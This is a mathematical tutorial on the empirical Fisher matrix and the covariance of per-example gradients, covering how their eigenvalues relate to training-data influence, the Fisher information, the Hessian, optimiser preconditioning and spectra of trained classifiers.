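# The empirical Fisher and the covariance of per-example gradients: what their eigenvalues say about training-data influence

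## What does the second moment of per-example gradients record?

The empirical Fisher is a matrix that summarises how individual training examples push on a model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each example has a gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises the model's error on that example fastest. Taking the outer product of each gradient with itself and averaging over the training set gives a table of which parameters the examples push on together, and how hard. Some optimisers use a version of this table to scale their steps. Researchers also use it to study how much particular training data influenced a model, usually by splitting it into eigenvectors, which are directions in parameter space, and eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the training set pushes along each direction.

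### From an example to a gradient

A model's p parameters define a point θ in p-dimensional space. The loss ℓ_i(θ) on training example i is small when the model's output fits the label, and training lowers the average loss over all n examples. The per-example gradient g_i is the vector of the p partial derivatives of ℓ_i, computed with the example's actual label. The loss on example i rises fastest along g_i, so a gradient descent step on that example moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

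The usual loss for a classifier is softmax cross-entropy. The network outputs one score per class, softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the labelled class. The derivative of the loss with respect to the scores is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the label and 0 elsewhere (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025, *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*). Suppose a model assigns probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three classes. If the label is the first class, the derivative is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). If someone has mislabelled the example as the third class, the derivative is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9), which is about three times as long.

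The chain rule carries this difference back to the parameters. In the last layer, g_i contains every product of an entry of the difference with an entry of the layer's input feature vector, which has a constant 1 appended for the bias. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (Bathula and Joshi, 2026), a study of mislabelled training data, uses this form. The length of such a gradient depends on how wrong the prediction is and on how large the features are, so an example that the model already classifies correctly with near certainty has a gradient of almost zero.

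### The matrix and its eigenvalues

The outer product g gᵀ of a gradient with itself is a p by p matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th entry of g times the b-th. The empirical Fisher is the average of these matrices over the training set:

M = (1/n) Σ_i g_i g_iᵀ

*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) uses a sum instead of the average in this formula, so the eigenvalues are n times as large but the eigenvectors are the same.

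An eigenvector of M is a direction u, taken here to have length 1, that M stretches without turning: Mu = λu. The stretching factor λ is the eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ from the left shows what it measures:

λ = uᵀMu = (1/n) Σ_i (u·g_i)²

The dot product u·g_i is the projection of example i's gradient on u, so an eigenvalue of the empirical Fisher is the mean squared projection of the training gradients on its eigenvector and cannot be negative. The largest eigenvalue belongs to the direction with the greatest mean squared projection, and each later one belongs to the direction with the greatest mean squared projection among those orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The eigenvalues sum to the mean squared length of the gradients. If an eigenvalue is zero, every g_i is orthogonal to its eigenvector u, and a small step along u does not change the loss on any training example to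 first order.

### Three gradients worked through

Take a model with two parameters and three training examples, whose gradients are (3, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1). The outer product of (3, 0) with itself has a 9 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and that of (0, 1) has a 1 in the bottom right. Summing the three matrices and dividing by 3 gives

M = diag(6, 1/3)

a matrix with 6 and 1/3 on the diagonal and zeros off it. Its eigenvectors are the two axes. Along the first axis the squared projections are 9, 9 and 0, with mean 6. Along the second they are 0, 0 and 1, with mean 1/3. The direction that two examples share has the large eigenvalue, and the direction that only the third example uses has the small one.

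This pattern is the main reason people look in M for traces of individual training data. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, give the reasoning for the Fisher information, a close relative of M. Directions that encode features common to many examples should line up and reinforce one another in the average. Directions that encode the memory of one example should be nearly orthogonal to the rest, so the average shrinks them by a factor of about n. In M, a direction has eigenvalue a² if all n gradients have projection a on it, and a²/n if only one does. On the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images that Bernstein and colleagues used, the shared direction's eigenvalue would be 50,000 times larger.

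That argument requires gradients of comparable length, which the toy example doesn't have. Its eigenvalues, 6 and 1/3, differ by a factor of 18. Sharing accounts for a factor of 2, and the greater length of the shared gradients for a factor of 9. Had the gradients been (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, √2), both eigenvalues would have been 2/3, and the spectrum (the list of eigenvalues) would not have distinguished the shared direction from the unshared one. Gradient lengths can also differ widely in real classifiers. If a two-class model puts 99.9% on the correct label, the difference vector has length about 0.0014, but if it puts 99.9% on the wrong label, the length is about 1.41, roughly a thousand times greater. To match a direction shared by 50,000 examples, a lone gradient needs to be only about 224 times longer than theirs (roughly the square root of 50,000). So if the features are of similar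 size, one badly fitted example can outweigh everything the well-fitted ones have in common.

Squaring also discards the sign of a projection. If we replace the second gradient by (−3, 0), M stays the same, but the first two gradients now point in opposite directions, so a small step that lowers the loss on one example raises it on the other. A large eigenvalue shows that the gradients have large projections along that direction, but not whether those projections have the same sign. Checking that requires the mean gradient or the projections themselves.

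### Subtracting the mean

Write ḡ for the mean of the n gradients, which is also the gradient of the average training loss. The gradient covariance is the average outer product of the deviations from this mean, and multiplying out the brackets gives

C = (1/n) Σ_i (g_i − ḡ)(g_i − ḡ)ᵀ = M − ḡḡᵀ

The empirical Fisher equals the covariance of the per-example gradients plus the outer product of the mean gradient with itself. Along any direction u, the variance of the gradients' components therefore equals their mean square minus the square of their mean.

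In the three-gradient example ḡ = (2, 1/3). Its outer product has 4 and 1/9 on the diagonal and 2/3 off it, so

C = [[2, −2/3], [−2/3, 2/9]]

with eigenvalues 20/9 and 0. Centring has changed more than the numbers. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 20/9 points along (3, −1), which is the line from the third example's gradient to the other two, and the direction at right angles to it, (1, 3), has no variance because all three gradients have the same projection on it. The third example, the source of just 1/19 of the total of M's eigenvalues, now supplies two thirds of the variance, since it lies twice as far from the mean as either of the others. Someone who read influence off the centred matrix would rank the examples the other way round.

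Honeine (2014), in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*, worked out how far centring can move eigenvalues in general. Centring reduces their sum by the squared length of the mean, which is 37/9 here. The j-th largest eigenvalue of C lies between the j-th and (j+1)-th largest eigenvalues of M. In the example, 20/9 lies between 6 and 1/3. No such bound holds for the eigenvectors, which in the example have turned away from the axes.

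How much of this holds in a trained network depends on the mean gradient ḡ. At an exact minimum of the average training loss, ḡ is zero and M equals C. The projections of the per-example gradients onto any direction then sum to zero, so no direction can have a nonzero projection from only one example. (The toy gradients, whose mean is (2, 1/3), represent a model still in training.) With a penalty on large weights, training stops where the mean gradient balances the gradient of the penalty, so ḡ is generally not zero.

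Away from a minimum, the second moment and the covariance differ by ḡḡᵀ. *DOME* (2025) gives an argument for ignoring this term when the scatter of the gradients is much larger than their mean. *Fishr* (2021) provides some experimental support. Its training method, which matches gradient variances across several data sources, scored 67.8 on the DomainBed benchmark with both centred and uncentred variances. But the method uses only the diagonal of the matrix, and a benchmark score is a weak test of individual eigenvectors. A mean that is small relative to the total scatter can still account for most of the second moment along a direction with a small eigenvalue. Bathula and Joshi centre the gradients on purpose, because they want to measure the spread across examples and not the total size.

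Another software error keeps the mean and discards the scatter. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, examined implementations of elastic weight consolidation, a method that preserves a network's old skills by penalising changes to parameters with large diagonal entries in a Fisher matrix. Those entries should be computed by squaring each example's gradient and then averaging, but popular libraries add up the gradients of a whole batch and then square the result. With the three toy gradients in one batch, averaging before squaring gives (4, 1/9), the part that centring removes, instead of (6, 1/3). Van de Ven found that the best accuracy on an image benchmark was nearly unchanged, at 83.4% for the batched version against 83.3%, though the two versions worked best at different penalty strengths. The error is more serious for questions about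 single training examples, because merging the batch removes everything specific to one example.

### The same spectrum from a smaller table

M has p² entries. Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysGuard*, use its top eigenvectors to protect what a network has learned from physics simulations while they fine-tune it on real measurements, and even the smallest of their networks has 3.5 million parameters. The full matrix would have about 12 trillion entries. They avoid building it, as most authors do, by means of the Gram matrix, the n by n table K whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product g_i·g_j. (They apply the method one layer at a time.)

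Stack the gradients as the rows of an n by p matrix G. Then M = GᵀG/n and K = GGᵀ. Suppose v is an eigenvector of K with length 1 and eigenvalue κ > 0. Multiplying Kv = κv by Gᵀ/n from the left gives

M(Gᵀv) = (κ/n)(Gᵀv)

so Gᵀv is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue κ/n. Its squared length is vᵀKv = κ, and dividing by the root of that gives a direction of length 1:

u = Gᵀv / √κ

The argument also works in reverse, so K/n and M have the same non-zero eigenvalues. *ViViT* (2021) proves, for another curvature matrix with the same structure, that eigenvectors recovered this way stay orthogonal.

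M has at most n non-zero eigenvalues, however many parameters the model has, because K has only n eigenvalues. With a million parameters and a thousand examples, at least 999,000 of M's eigenvalues are zero. The gradient covariance has at most n − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, because the centred gradients add up to zero, so each one is minus the sum of the others.

For the three toy gradients K is

[[9, 9, 0], [9, 9, 0], [0, 0, 1]]

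with eigenvalues 18, 1 and 0. Dividing by n = 3 gives 6, 1/3 and 0, the spectrum of M with one extra zero. The eigenvector for 18 is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Then Gᵀv = (3√2, 0), and dividing by √18 = 3√2 gives u = (1, 0), the first axis again.

The Gram eigenvector v has one entry per training example. By the formula for u, each parameter-space eigenvector is a sum of the training gradients weighted by these entries. It also follows that u·g_i = √κ v_i, so v_i² is example i's share of the eigenvalue. In the toy case, the first two examples each account for half of the large eigenvalue, and the third accounts for all of the small one.

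The entries of K also describe influence over a single training step. A small step of size η on example i changes the loss on example j by about −η g_i·g_j. A step on the first toy example lowers the loss on the second by about 9η and leaves the third alone. In *On the Interpretability of Regularisation for Neural Networks Through Model Gradient Similarity*, Szolnoky, Andersson and colleagues (2022) describe such a dot product as the influence that learning one example has over another, although they use gradients of the model's output, not its loss. Estimates of what would happen if an example had been missing from training altogether also use the inverse of a curvature matrix, and M is one candidate for that matrix.

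### Names

Papers use different names for these matrices. Kunstner and colleagues report that authors close to statistics use "empirical Fisher" for a matrix built from labels the model would predict, while machine-learning authors use it for the one built from the actual labels. They adopt the machine-learning usage but call the name a "misnomer" and suggest that "non-central second moment" describes the matrix better. *On the interplay between noise and curvature* (2019) avoids the name "empirical Fisher" for the actual-label matrix because that matrix need not approach the Fisher information even with unlimited data. "Covariance" can also mislead, since the "empirical gradient covariance" in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) is an average with no mean subtracted. *ASDL* (2023), which describes a software library for optimisers, reserves "batched empirical Fisher" for the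 version that squares batch gradients.

From here on, "empirical Fisher" means M, which is computed with the actual labels and averaged over the n training examples, without subtracting the mean. "Gradient covariance" means C. "Fisher information" means the same average as M, but with labels drawn from the model's own predictions, and "Hessian" means the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. When a paper uses one of these names for something else, we describe the matrix its formula defines. We distinguish the four matrices because they are in general different, as *Rethinking Bregman Divergences in Kronecker-Factored Optimizers* (2026) notes.

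## How does the empirical Fisher differ from the Fisher information and the Hessian?

The Hessian H describes how the average training loss curves around the current parameters. Using the empirical Fisher M in place of H usually means approximating H by the Fisher information F, and then F by M. The first approximation has a sound basis for the common losses. The second requires the training labels to resemble samples from the model's own predictions, which is often untrue of trained networks.

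### Splitting the Hessian

Take a model with one parameter and one output f(θ). The loss depends on θ only through the output, so ℓ = c(f(θ)), and differentiating twice gives

ℓ″ = c″(f) · f′² + c′(f) · f″

The first term is the curvature of the loss function multiplied by the square of the model's slope, and the second is the slope of the loss function multiplied by the model's curvature.

The same split works with many parameters and outputs. Let J_i be the Jacobian on example i, which is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every parameter. Let A_i be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and s_ik the slope of the loss with respect to output k. Then

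H = (1/n) Σ_i J_iᵀ A_i J_i + (1/n) Σ_i Σ_k s_ik ∇²f_ik

The first sum is the Gauss-Newton matrix. It is the Hessian the loss would have if the outputs were linear in the parameters, because every ∇²f_ik would then be zero. Squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the outputs, so for them the Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, although the Hessian of a neural network's loss can have some.

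For a single output and the squared error ½(f − y)², the slope is the residual r = f − y and the second derivative is 1:

H = (1/n) Σ_i ∇f_i ∇f_iᵀ + (1/n) Σ_i r_i ∇²f_i

The second sum shrinks as the residuals shrink. Kunstner and colleagues prove that, in the general case, the total size of the slopes s_ik and how sharply the model can curve limit the difference between the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix. The difference is zero if the model fits the data perfectly.

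In networks with ReLU activations, which are piecewise linear, the Hessian can differ from the Gauss-Newton matrix because the output contains products of weights from different layers. For example, the output w₂ · max(w₁x, 0) has the mixed second derivative x wherever w₁x is positive, which gives the Hessian a residual term that the Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, states that the two matrices coincide wherever the Hessian is defined. That is right for the weights within one layer, but it overlooks these products across layers.

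### Why the Fisher information is a Gauss-Newton matrix

Cross-entropy loss is −log P(y), where P(y) is the probability that the model gives the label y. Squared error fits the same pattern if we read the output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. In the Fisher information, the labels come from this predicted distribution:

F = (1/n) Σ_i E_y [g_i(y) g_i(y)ᵀ], with y drawn from the model's prediction for input i

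Here g_i(y) is the gradient that example i would have if its label were y. Martens explains that if the parameters move by a small step d, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½ dᵀFd. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, so F describes how sensitive the predictions are to the parameters, whether or not the predictions are right.

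F can also be written with second derivatives. Differentiating −log P twice gives

−∇² log P = (∇ log P)(∇ log P)ᵀ − ∇²P / P

If we average over the labels, weighting each by its probability P(y), the weight cancels the denominator of the last term, which becomes the sum of ∇²P(y) over all labels. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the second derivative of their sum is zero and the last term vanishes. The outer products and the second derivatives therefore have the same average. The last term need not vanish for a single label or for the average over the actual labels.

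For the classifier that assigned probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores has squared length 0.14 if the label is the first class, 1.14 if it is the second and 1.34 if it is the third. The average of these, weighted by the three probabilities, is 0.46. The second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores form the matrix diag(π) − ππᵀ, where π is the vector of probabilities. Its diagonal entries also sum to 0.46 (0.21 + 0.16 + 0.09), whichever label is correct.

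The link to the Gauss-Newton matrix follows from the chain rule. The gradient g_i(y) is J_iᵀ times the slope s_i(y), and the Jacobian does not depend on the label, so it can come out of the expectation:

F = (1/n) Σ_i J_iᵀ E_y[s_i(y) s_i(y)ᵀ] J_i = (1/n) Σ_i J_iᵀ E_y[A_i(y)] J_i

For squared error, A_i is the identity matrix, and for softmax cross-entropy it is diag(π) − ππᵀ. Neither depends on y, so taking the expectation over y leaves A_i unchanged, and F equals the Gauss-Newton matrix. Dangel and colleagues stress that the expectation can be dropped only when F is written with second derivatives. The outer product s_i(y) s_i(y)ᵀ depends on the label, so dropping its expectation gives a different matrix.

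The identity depends on how one sets up the loss. Martens proves it for exponential families (which include the normal and categorical distributions) when the network outputs their natural parameters. For a classifier, this means treating softmax as part of the loss rather than as the network's last layer. The identity can fail for a network that predicts both the mean and the variance of a normal distribution, because the second derivatives may depend on the label and the loss may not be convex.

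Soen and Sun point out in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators* that F does not equal the expected second derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters when the activations have kinks, as in ReLU networks. The Gauss-Newton identity still holds for these networks because the derivation above uses the equality only for derivatives with respect to the outputs, where the loss is smooth.

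### Putting in the actual labels

Replacing the model's labels by the actual ones in the outer-product form turns F into M. For squared error with one output, g_i = r_i ∇f_i, and the two matrices are

M = (1/n) Σ_i r_i² ∇f_i ∇f_iᵀ

F = (1/n) Σ_i ∇f_i ∇f_iᵀ

An example with a residual of 3 counts nine times as much in M as in F, and one with a residual of 0.1 counts a hundredth as much. If the size of the residual doesn't depend on the input, M is roughly F times the mean squared residual, so the eigenvectors agree and only the scale of the eigenvalues differs. If the model fits some kinds of input worse than others, the eigenvectors of M turn towards the inputs it fits badly.

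In binary logistic regression, let p be the predicted probability of class 1 (not the number of parameters, as elsewhere) and let y be 0 or 1. Each example contributes the outer product of its feature vector with itself, weighted by (p − y)² in M and by p(1 − p) in F. The Hessian has the same weight as F because the logit is linear in the parameters.

| Predicted p | Actual label y | Weight in M, (p − y)² | Weight in F, p(1 − p) | M relative to F |
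|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | equal |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99 times smaller |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 99 times larger |

If a model predicts p = 0.99 for 100 examples and is well calibrated, about 99 of them have label 1 and one has label 0. The mean weight in M is then (99 × 0.0001 + 0.9801)/100 = 0.0099, exactly as in F. If all 100 have label 1, the mean weight in M is 1/99 of its value in F. If five have label 0, it is about five times its value in F.

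Even in the calibrated case, M and F weight the examples differently. The one example with label 0 contributes 99% of the total weight in M but only 1% in F. Unless its features resemble those of the other 99, the two matrices will have different eigenvectors, and the difference averages out only over many such groups.

If a data set contains the same image twice, once with the right label and once with the wrong one, the two copies contribute equally to F, because F does not depend on the labels. If the model gives the right label a probability of 0.99, the mislabelled copy has 9,801 times the weight of the other in M. M therefore contains information about individual labels that F lacks. This matters to anyone using M to study training data, but it also makes M a poor estimate of curvature.

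M also has a lower rank than F. For a classifier with C classes, M has at most n non-zero eigenvalues, whereas F can have up to n(C − 1). With ten classes, F's maximum is nine times M's.

By a formal argument that Kunstner and colleagues trace to a 2018 review by Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, M is itself a Gauss-Newton matrix. If the model's output is the probability P(y_i) of the actual label and the loss is −log, then the second derivative of −log b is 1/b², and ∇P ∇Pᵀ / P² equals g_i g_iᵀ. Kunstner and colleagues accept the algebra but not the conclusion. An ordinary Gauss-Newton matrix is a good approximation to the Hessian when the slope of the loss is near zero, but the slope of −log b is −1/b, which is at least 1 in size for any probability. Splitting the output and loss this way therefore gives no reason to expect the discarded term to be small, however good the fit.

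In the table's second row, where p = 0.99 and y = 1, the term that M discards accounts for 0.0098 of the total curvature of 0.0099 with respect to the output. To exclude such cases, Kunstner and colleagues propose that the definition of a Gauss-Newton matrix also require that the slope of the outer function be able to reach zero.

### When the matrices agree

M, F and H agree under two conditions. The model must be correctly specified, which means that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true probabilities of the labels given the inputs. There must also be enough data, relative to the model's capacity, for training to find that setting. The actual labels are then draws from the model's own predictions, so M is an average over random samples with expected value F, and it approaches F as n grows. H also approaches F, because it averages second derivatives over the same labels.

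Authors often shorten this to the claim that M approaches F near a minimum, or when the model fits the data well. Kunstner and colleagues tested that claim with logistic regression on 1,000 artificial points in two dimensions, split evenly between two classes with normally distributed features. When the classes had the same covariance matrix, which makes logistic regression correctly specified, the quadratic approximation built from M closely matched the one built from F at the minimum of the loss.

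Kunstner and colleagues then violated the assumption in two ways. In one data set, the features of one class had three times the variance of the other's. In the other data set, the two features were positively correlated in one class and negatively correlated in the other. M was a poor approximation of F in both cases, again at the exact minimum and with the same number of points. The misspecified models classified at least 85% of the points correctly, compared with 73% for the correctly specified one, so a model's accuracy does not show whether M approximates F well.

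Kunstner and colleagues repeated the comparison with linear regression, where the residual weights can be used to predict how M will differ from F. In one case, the noise in the data had twice the variance that the model assumed, so M should be about 2F, with the same eigenvectors as F and eigenvalues twice as large. In another, the true relationship had a quadratic term that the straight line could not fit. This made the residuals larger at some inputs than at others, which changes the relative weights. Across these examples, they report errors of both scale and direction.

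A large neural network can represent almost any relationship, so it may avoid misspecification, but this capacity makes the second condition harder to meet. When a network fits every training label, all the g_i approach zero, and so does M, but the Hessian generally does not.

### What happens to an optimiser

Researchers have tested M mostly as a preconditioner, a matrix whose inverse multiplies the gradient before each step. Preconditioning with F gives natural gradient descent. Preconditioning is meant to produce long steps in flat directions and short ones in steep directions, so a matrix with the wrong eigenvalues produces steps of the wrong length.

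Martens gives an example with one parameter, one training example and the loss ½θ². The gradient is θ. The Fisher information F and the Hessian are both 1, but the empirical Fisher M is θ². A step of size α preconditioned with F takes θ to (1 − α)θ, which converges quickly. Preconditioning with M takes it to θ − α/θ, so the steps grow as θ approaches the minimum. With α = 0.1 and θ = 0.1, the step with F takes θ to 0.09, while the step with M takes it to −0.9.

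Taking the square root of M, as some optimisers do, makes every step the same length. The parameter then jumps back and forth across the minimum unless α shrinks over time. Martens found that, for powers of M from ½ to 1, the iteration fails to converge at 1 and converges at lower powers only if α shrinks fast enough.

Kunstner and colleagues compared the two preconditioners on real data with linear models, using the full training set for every step. They chose the step size and the damping (a constant added to every eigenvalue before inversion) for each method by grid search, and ran 100 steps. On a1a, a classification data set, M did about as well as F. On a breast cancer data set, M's steps pointed in roughly the right direction but had the wrong lengths. On Boston house prices, a regression problem, some of M's steps pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient. The starting point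 favoured M in the two classification problems, because all parameters were zero. Every prediction was therefore 0.5, which makes M and F equal.

The step sizes that the search selected show the scaling problem most clearly. Across seven data sets, the best step size ranged from about 0.18 to 1.8 for natural gradient descent and from about 0.04 to 2,400 with M. The best step size also depended on the starting point. On the Boston data, M worked nearly as well as F when training began close to the minimum, but when it began far away, the large gradients made M large and the steps tiny.

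These are small linear problems that Kunstner and colleagues picked as counterexamples. They refute the claim that M reliably captures curvature, but give no measure of how far off it is in a typical network. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, examined larger models and identified a mechanism. Suppose the per-example gradients, the rows of G, are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as examples. With negligible damping, the step preconditioned with M is

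Δθ = −η Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹ **1**

where η is the step size and **1** is a vector of n ones. Multiplying by G gives the first-order change in each example's loss, which is −η for every one of them. The step tries to lower all the losses by the same amount, including those that are already close to zero. Since a well-fitted example has a short gradient, lowering its loss by a fixed amount takes a long move, and these examples end up dominating the step.

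Wu and colleagues estimated that a Gauss-Newton step lowers each example's loss in proportion to the squared length of that loss's gradient with respect to the model's outputs. They therefore replaced the vector of ones with those squared lengths. They tested the correction while fine-tuning the language model T5 and a vision transformer, in most cases with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The corrected steps were consistently closer to the exact natural gradient than steps based on M and depended less on the choice of damping. This suggests that much of the error in M's steps comes from how M weights the examples, and that the per-example gradients are still useful.

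### Gradient noise and the record in practice

Optimisers have nevertheless long used M. Adam, the most widely used optimiser, divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, which its inventors described as an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher information. AdaGrad and RMSProp use similar averages. Wu and colleagues report that M is also the default in many optimisers that approximate natural gradient descent. M is practical because the gradients are already available during training, and Martens notes that M can be computed even when the loss has no obvious probabilistic meaning.

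Kunstner and colleagues don't dispute this success, but they doubt that curvature explains it and suggest gradient noise instead. Stochastic gradient descent picks an example at random and uses its gradient g_i to estimate the mean gradient ḡ. M is exactly the second moment of this estimate, whatever the labels, the model or the stage of training.

For a single parameter whose gradient has mean ḡ and variance σ², the multiple of the noisy gradient that comes closest to ḡ on average is

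ḡ² / (ḡ² + σ²)

The denominator is the corresponding diagonal entry of M. A parameter with mean gradient 1 and no noise keeps its full step, and one with mean 1 and variance 9 keeps a tenth of it. In this reading, the step should be small where the entry in M is large because the gradient is unreliable there, even if the loss is flat. However, optimisers that divide by M or its square root leave out the squared mean in the formula's numerator. Kunstner and colleagues offered the idea as a possible explanation, and in 2025 Dangel and colleagues still regarded the question as partly open.

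*Adam or Gauss-Newton?* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) complicates both explanations. It compares scaling by squared gradients with scaling by the Gauss-Newton matrix. With one example per step, Adam's scaling uses the diagonal of M. The paper shows that in linear regression this scaling behaves like the Gauss-Newton matrix to the power −½, up to factors that depend on the loss. In that case, M captures the relative curvature of different directions but not the overall scale.

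Liu and colleagues also construct problems in which Adam's scaling converges faster than scaling by the Gauss-Newton matrix. In one, a variant of logistic regression, Adam is faster even when both methods use the Gauss-Newton eigenvectors. But the gradients in these problems come from the full data, so the squared gradient is ḡ² and contains no noise. The advantage therefore comes from the mean gradient, the part of M that centring removes. Liu and colleagues also cite experiments by Roulet and Agarwala in which Adam improved at small batch sizes when its denominator kept only the mean term. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Adam succeeds because it adapts to noise.

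How well M works in an optimiser is only weak evidence of its value for studying training data, because an optimiser can correct a badly scaled matrix with a different step size and takes many steps. Interpreting M as the second moment of the gradients is more relevant because it needs no approximation. M describes how the training examples' gradients are spread around zero, even if it estimates the curvature badly.

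### Names, and a cheap alternative

The conflicting names come from two separate choices: where the inputs come from and where the labels come from.

| Inputs | Labels | Name in statistics | Name in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full population | Drawn from the model | Fisher information | |
| Training set | Drawn from the model | Empirical Fisher | Fisher information |
| Training set | Actual labels | | Empirical Fisher |

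Statisticians call the matrix in the second row "empirical" because it uses the observed inputs. Soen and Sun add a more general term, the "data Fisher information", for the matrix whose labels come from the true distribution of the data. This matrix becomes M when the training set is used in place of that distribution. Martens complains that authors also call M "the Fisher" or "the Gauss-Newton". The confusion extends to software, where Kunstner and colleagues found that third parties had reimplemented K-FAC, an optimiser designed around F, using M instead. The safest way to tell which matrix the code computes is to check which labels it uses.

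F can be estimated by changing only the labels used to compute M. Each training input gets one label drawn at random from the model's predicted probabilities, and the outer products of the resulting gradients are averaged as before. The expected value of this average is exactly F. Kunstner and colleagues point out that this takes the same amount of computation as M, while Wu and colleagues describe it as taking more. Both are right in their own setting. During training, the gradients for the actual labels are already available, so sampled labels require an extra backward pass, but analysing a finished model requires computing the gradients either way.

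Some implementations use the most likely label instead of a random one, which reduces the noise but introduces a bias. For squared error, the most likely label is the prediction itself, so every gradient is zero and the resulting matrix is also zero.

An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. For the logistic example with p = 0.99, a single draw gives a weight of 0.0001 in 99 cases out of 100 and 0.9801 in the remaining one. The mean is the correct 0.0099, but the standard deviation is about ten times as large. Averaging over 10,000 such examples reduces the standard deviation to about a tenth of the mean. Soen and Sun measured this kind of noise in a four-layer classifier of handwritten digits, comparing the outer-product estimate with one based on second derivatives. The outer-product estimate was less noisy in the first three layers. In the last layer, the second-derivative estimate had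 no sampling noise, because the outputs are linear in those weights and so the second derivatives don't depend on the label.

For a classifier, the formula with diag(π) − ππᵀ gives F exactly, without sampling. It needs one Jacobian per input, which takes roughly one backward pass per class to compute. That is manageable with ten classes but not for a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

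## What does the spectrum look like in trained networks?

In trained classifiers, the gradient covariance typically has a few large eigenvalues followed by a long tail close to zero. The Hessian's spectrum has a similar shape. With C classes there are often C − 1 large eigenvalues, which come from the differences between the classes' average gradients. In several small networks the two matrices share most of their leading eigenvectors, but their later eigenvectors showed little agreement in the one available comparison.

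### Outliers and bulk

Researchers first described this shape for the Hessian. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017), Sagun, Evci and colleagues studied overparameterised networks, which have enough parameters to fit every training example. They distinguished a "bulk" of small eigenvalues from a few large "outliers" and traced both to the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian. Like the empirical Fisher M, that part is an average of outer products, but it weights the examples differently.

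Random matrix theory explains why a bulk appears even in data without structure. Suppose n vectors each have p independent entries with mean zero and variance σ². The variance is the same in every direction, but the eigenvalues of the average outer product differ because the sample is finite. For large n and p, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts the non-zero eigenvalues between σ²(1 − √(p/n))² and σ²(1 + √(p/n))². If there are four times as many parameters as examples (p = 4n), they range from σ² to 9σ².

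If one direction has a larger variance than the rest, it produces an outlier eigenvalue only when that variance exceeds σ²(1 + √(p/n)), which is 3σ² here. The further the variance is above this threshold, the closer the outlier's eigenvector is to the true direction. A weaker direction produces no separate eigenvalue, even though the examples share it. Real gradients don't have independent entries, so the formula illustrates the mechanism but isn't a reliable way to predict where a network's bulk will end.

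Later studies examined several matrices. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) compared the Hessian's leading eigenvectors at successive checkpoints (saved copies of a model) and found that the subspace they span settles early in training. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019) analysed the Fisher information with mean-field theory, an approximation for very wide networks. *The Universality Lens* (Feder, Urbanke and Fogel, 2025) cites that analysis among several studies that found many eigenvalues at or near zero. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) studied the Gauss-Newton matrix, which equals the Fisher information for cross-entropy.

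Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) reported in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* that the Hessian's eigenvalues follow a power law, so they fall along a roughly straight line when plotted against their rank on logarithmic axes. A pure power law would leave no gap between outliers and bulk, and networks differ in how clear the gap is.

*Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports nine outlier eigenvalues in an image classifier, the largest about 62,000 times the size of the bulk eigenvalues. It also measures how the estimate of their nine-dimensional subspace changes with the number of examples. Compared with a reference from 512 examples, the estimate from 128 examples was off by 24.2° on average, and the one from 256 examples by 14.3°.

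### Why C classes give C − 1 large eigenvalues

Examples of the same class tend to have similar gradients. For an example of class c, the derivative of the loss with respect to a class's score is negative for class c and positive for every other class. If the network also computes similar features for the examples of a class, their last-layer gradients are similar too.

To see what this does to the spectrum, let C stand for the number of classes from here on, and S for the gradient covariance. Class c has n_c examples with mean gradient m_c. For an example i in that class,

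g_i − ḡ = (g_i − m_c) + (m_c − ḡ)

The outer product of the right-hand side with itself has four terms. Two of them pair g_i − m_c with m_c − ḡ, and these vanish in the sum over the class, because the deviations g_i − m_c add up to zero. The other two terms give

S = S_between + S_within

S_between = Σ_c (n_c/n) (m_c − ḡ)(m_c − ḡ)ᵀ

S_within = (1/n) Σ_c Σ_{i in c} (g_i − m_c)(g_i − m_c)ᵀ

The overall mean ḡ is the average of the class means, weighted by class size. The C vectors m_c − ḡ therefore sum to zero under the same weights, so they span at most C − 1 dimensions. This means S_between has at most C − 1 non-zero eigenvalues.

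These eigenvalues stand out in S only if the spread within classes is small enough. By Weyl's inequality for sums of symmetric matrices, the (C − 1)-th eigenvalue of S is at least the (C − 1)-th eigenvalue of S_between, and the C-th eigenvalue of S is at most the largest eigenvalue of S_within. If the first bound is well above the second, S must have a gap after its first C − 1 eigenvalues.

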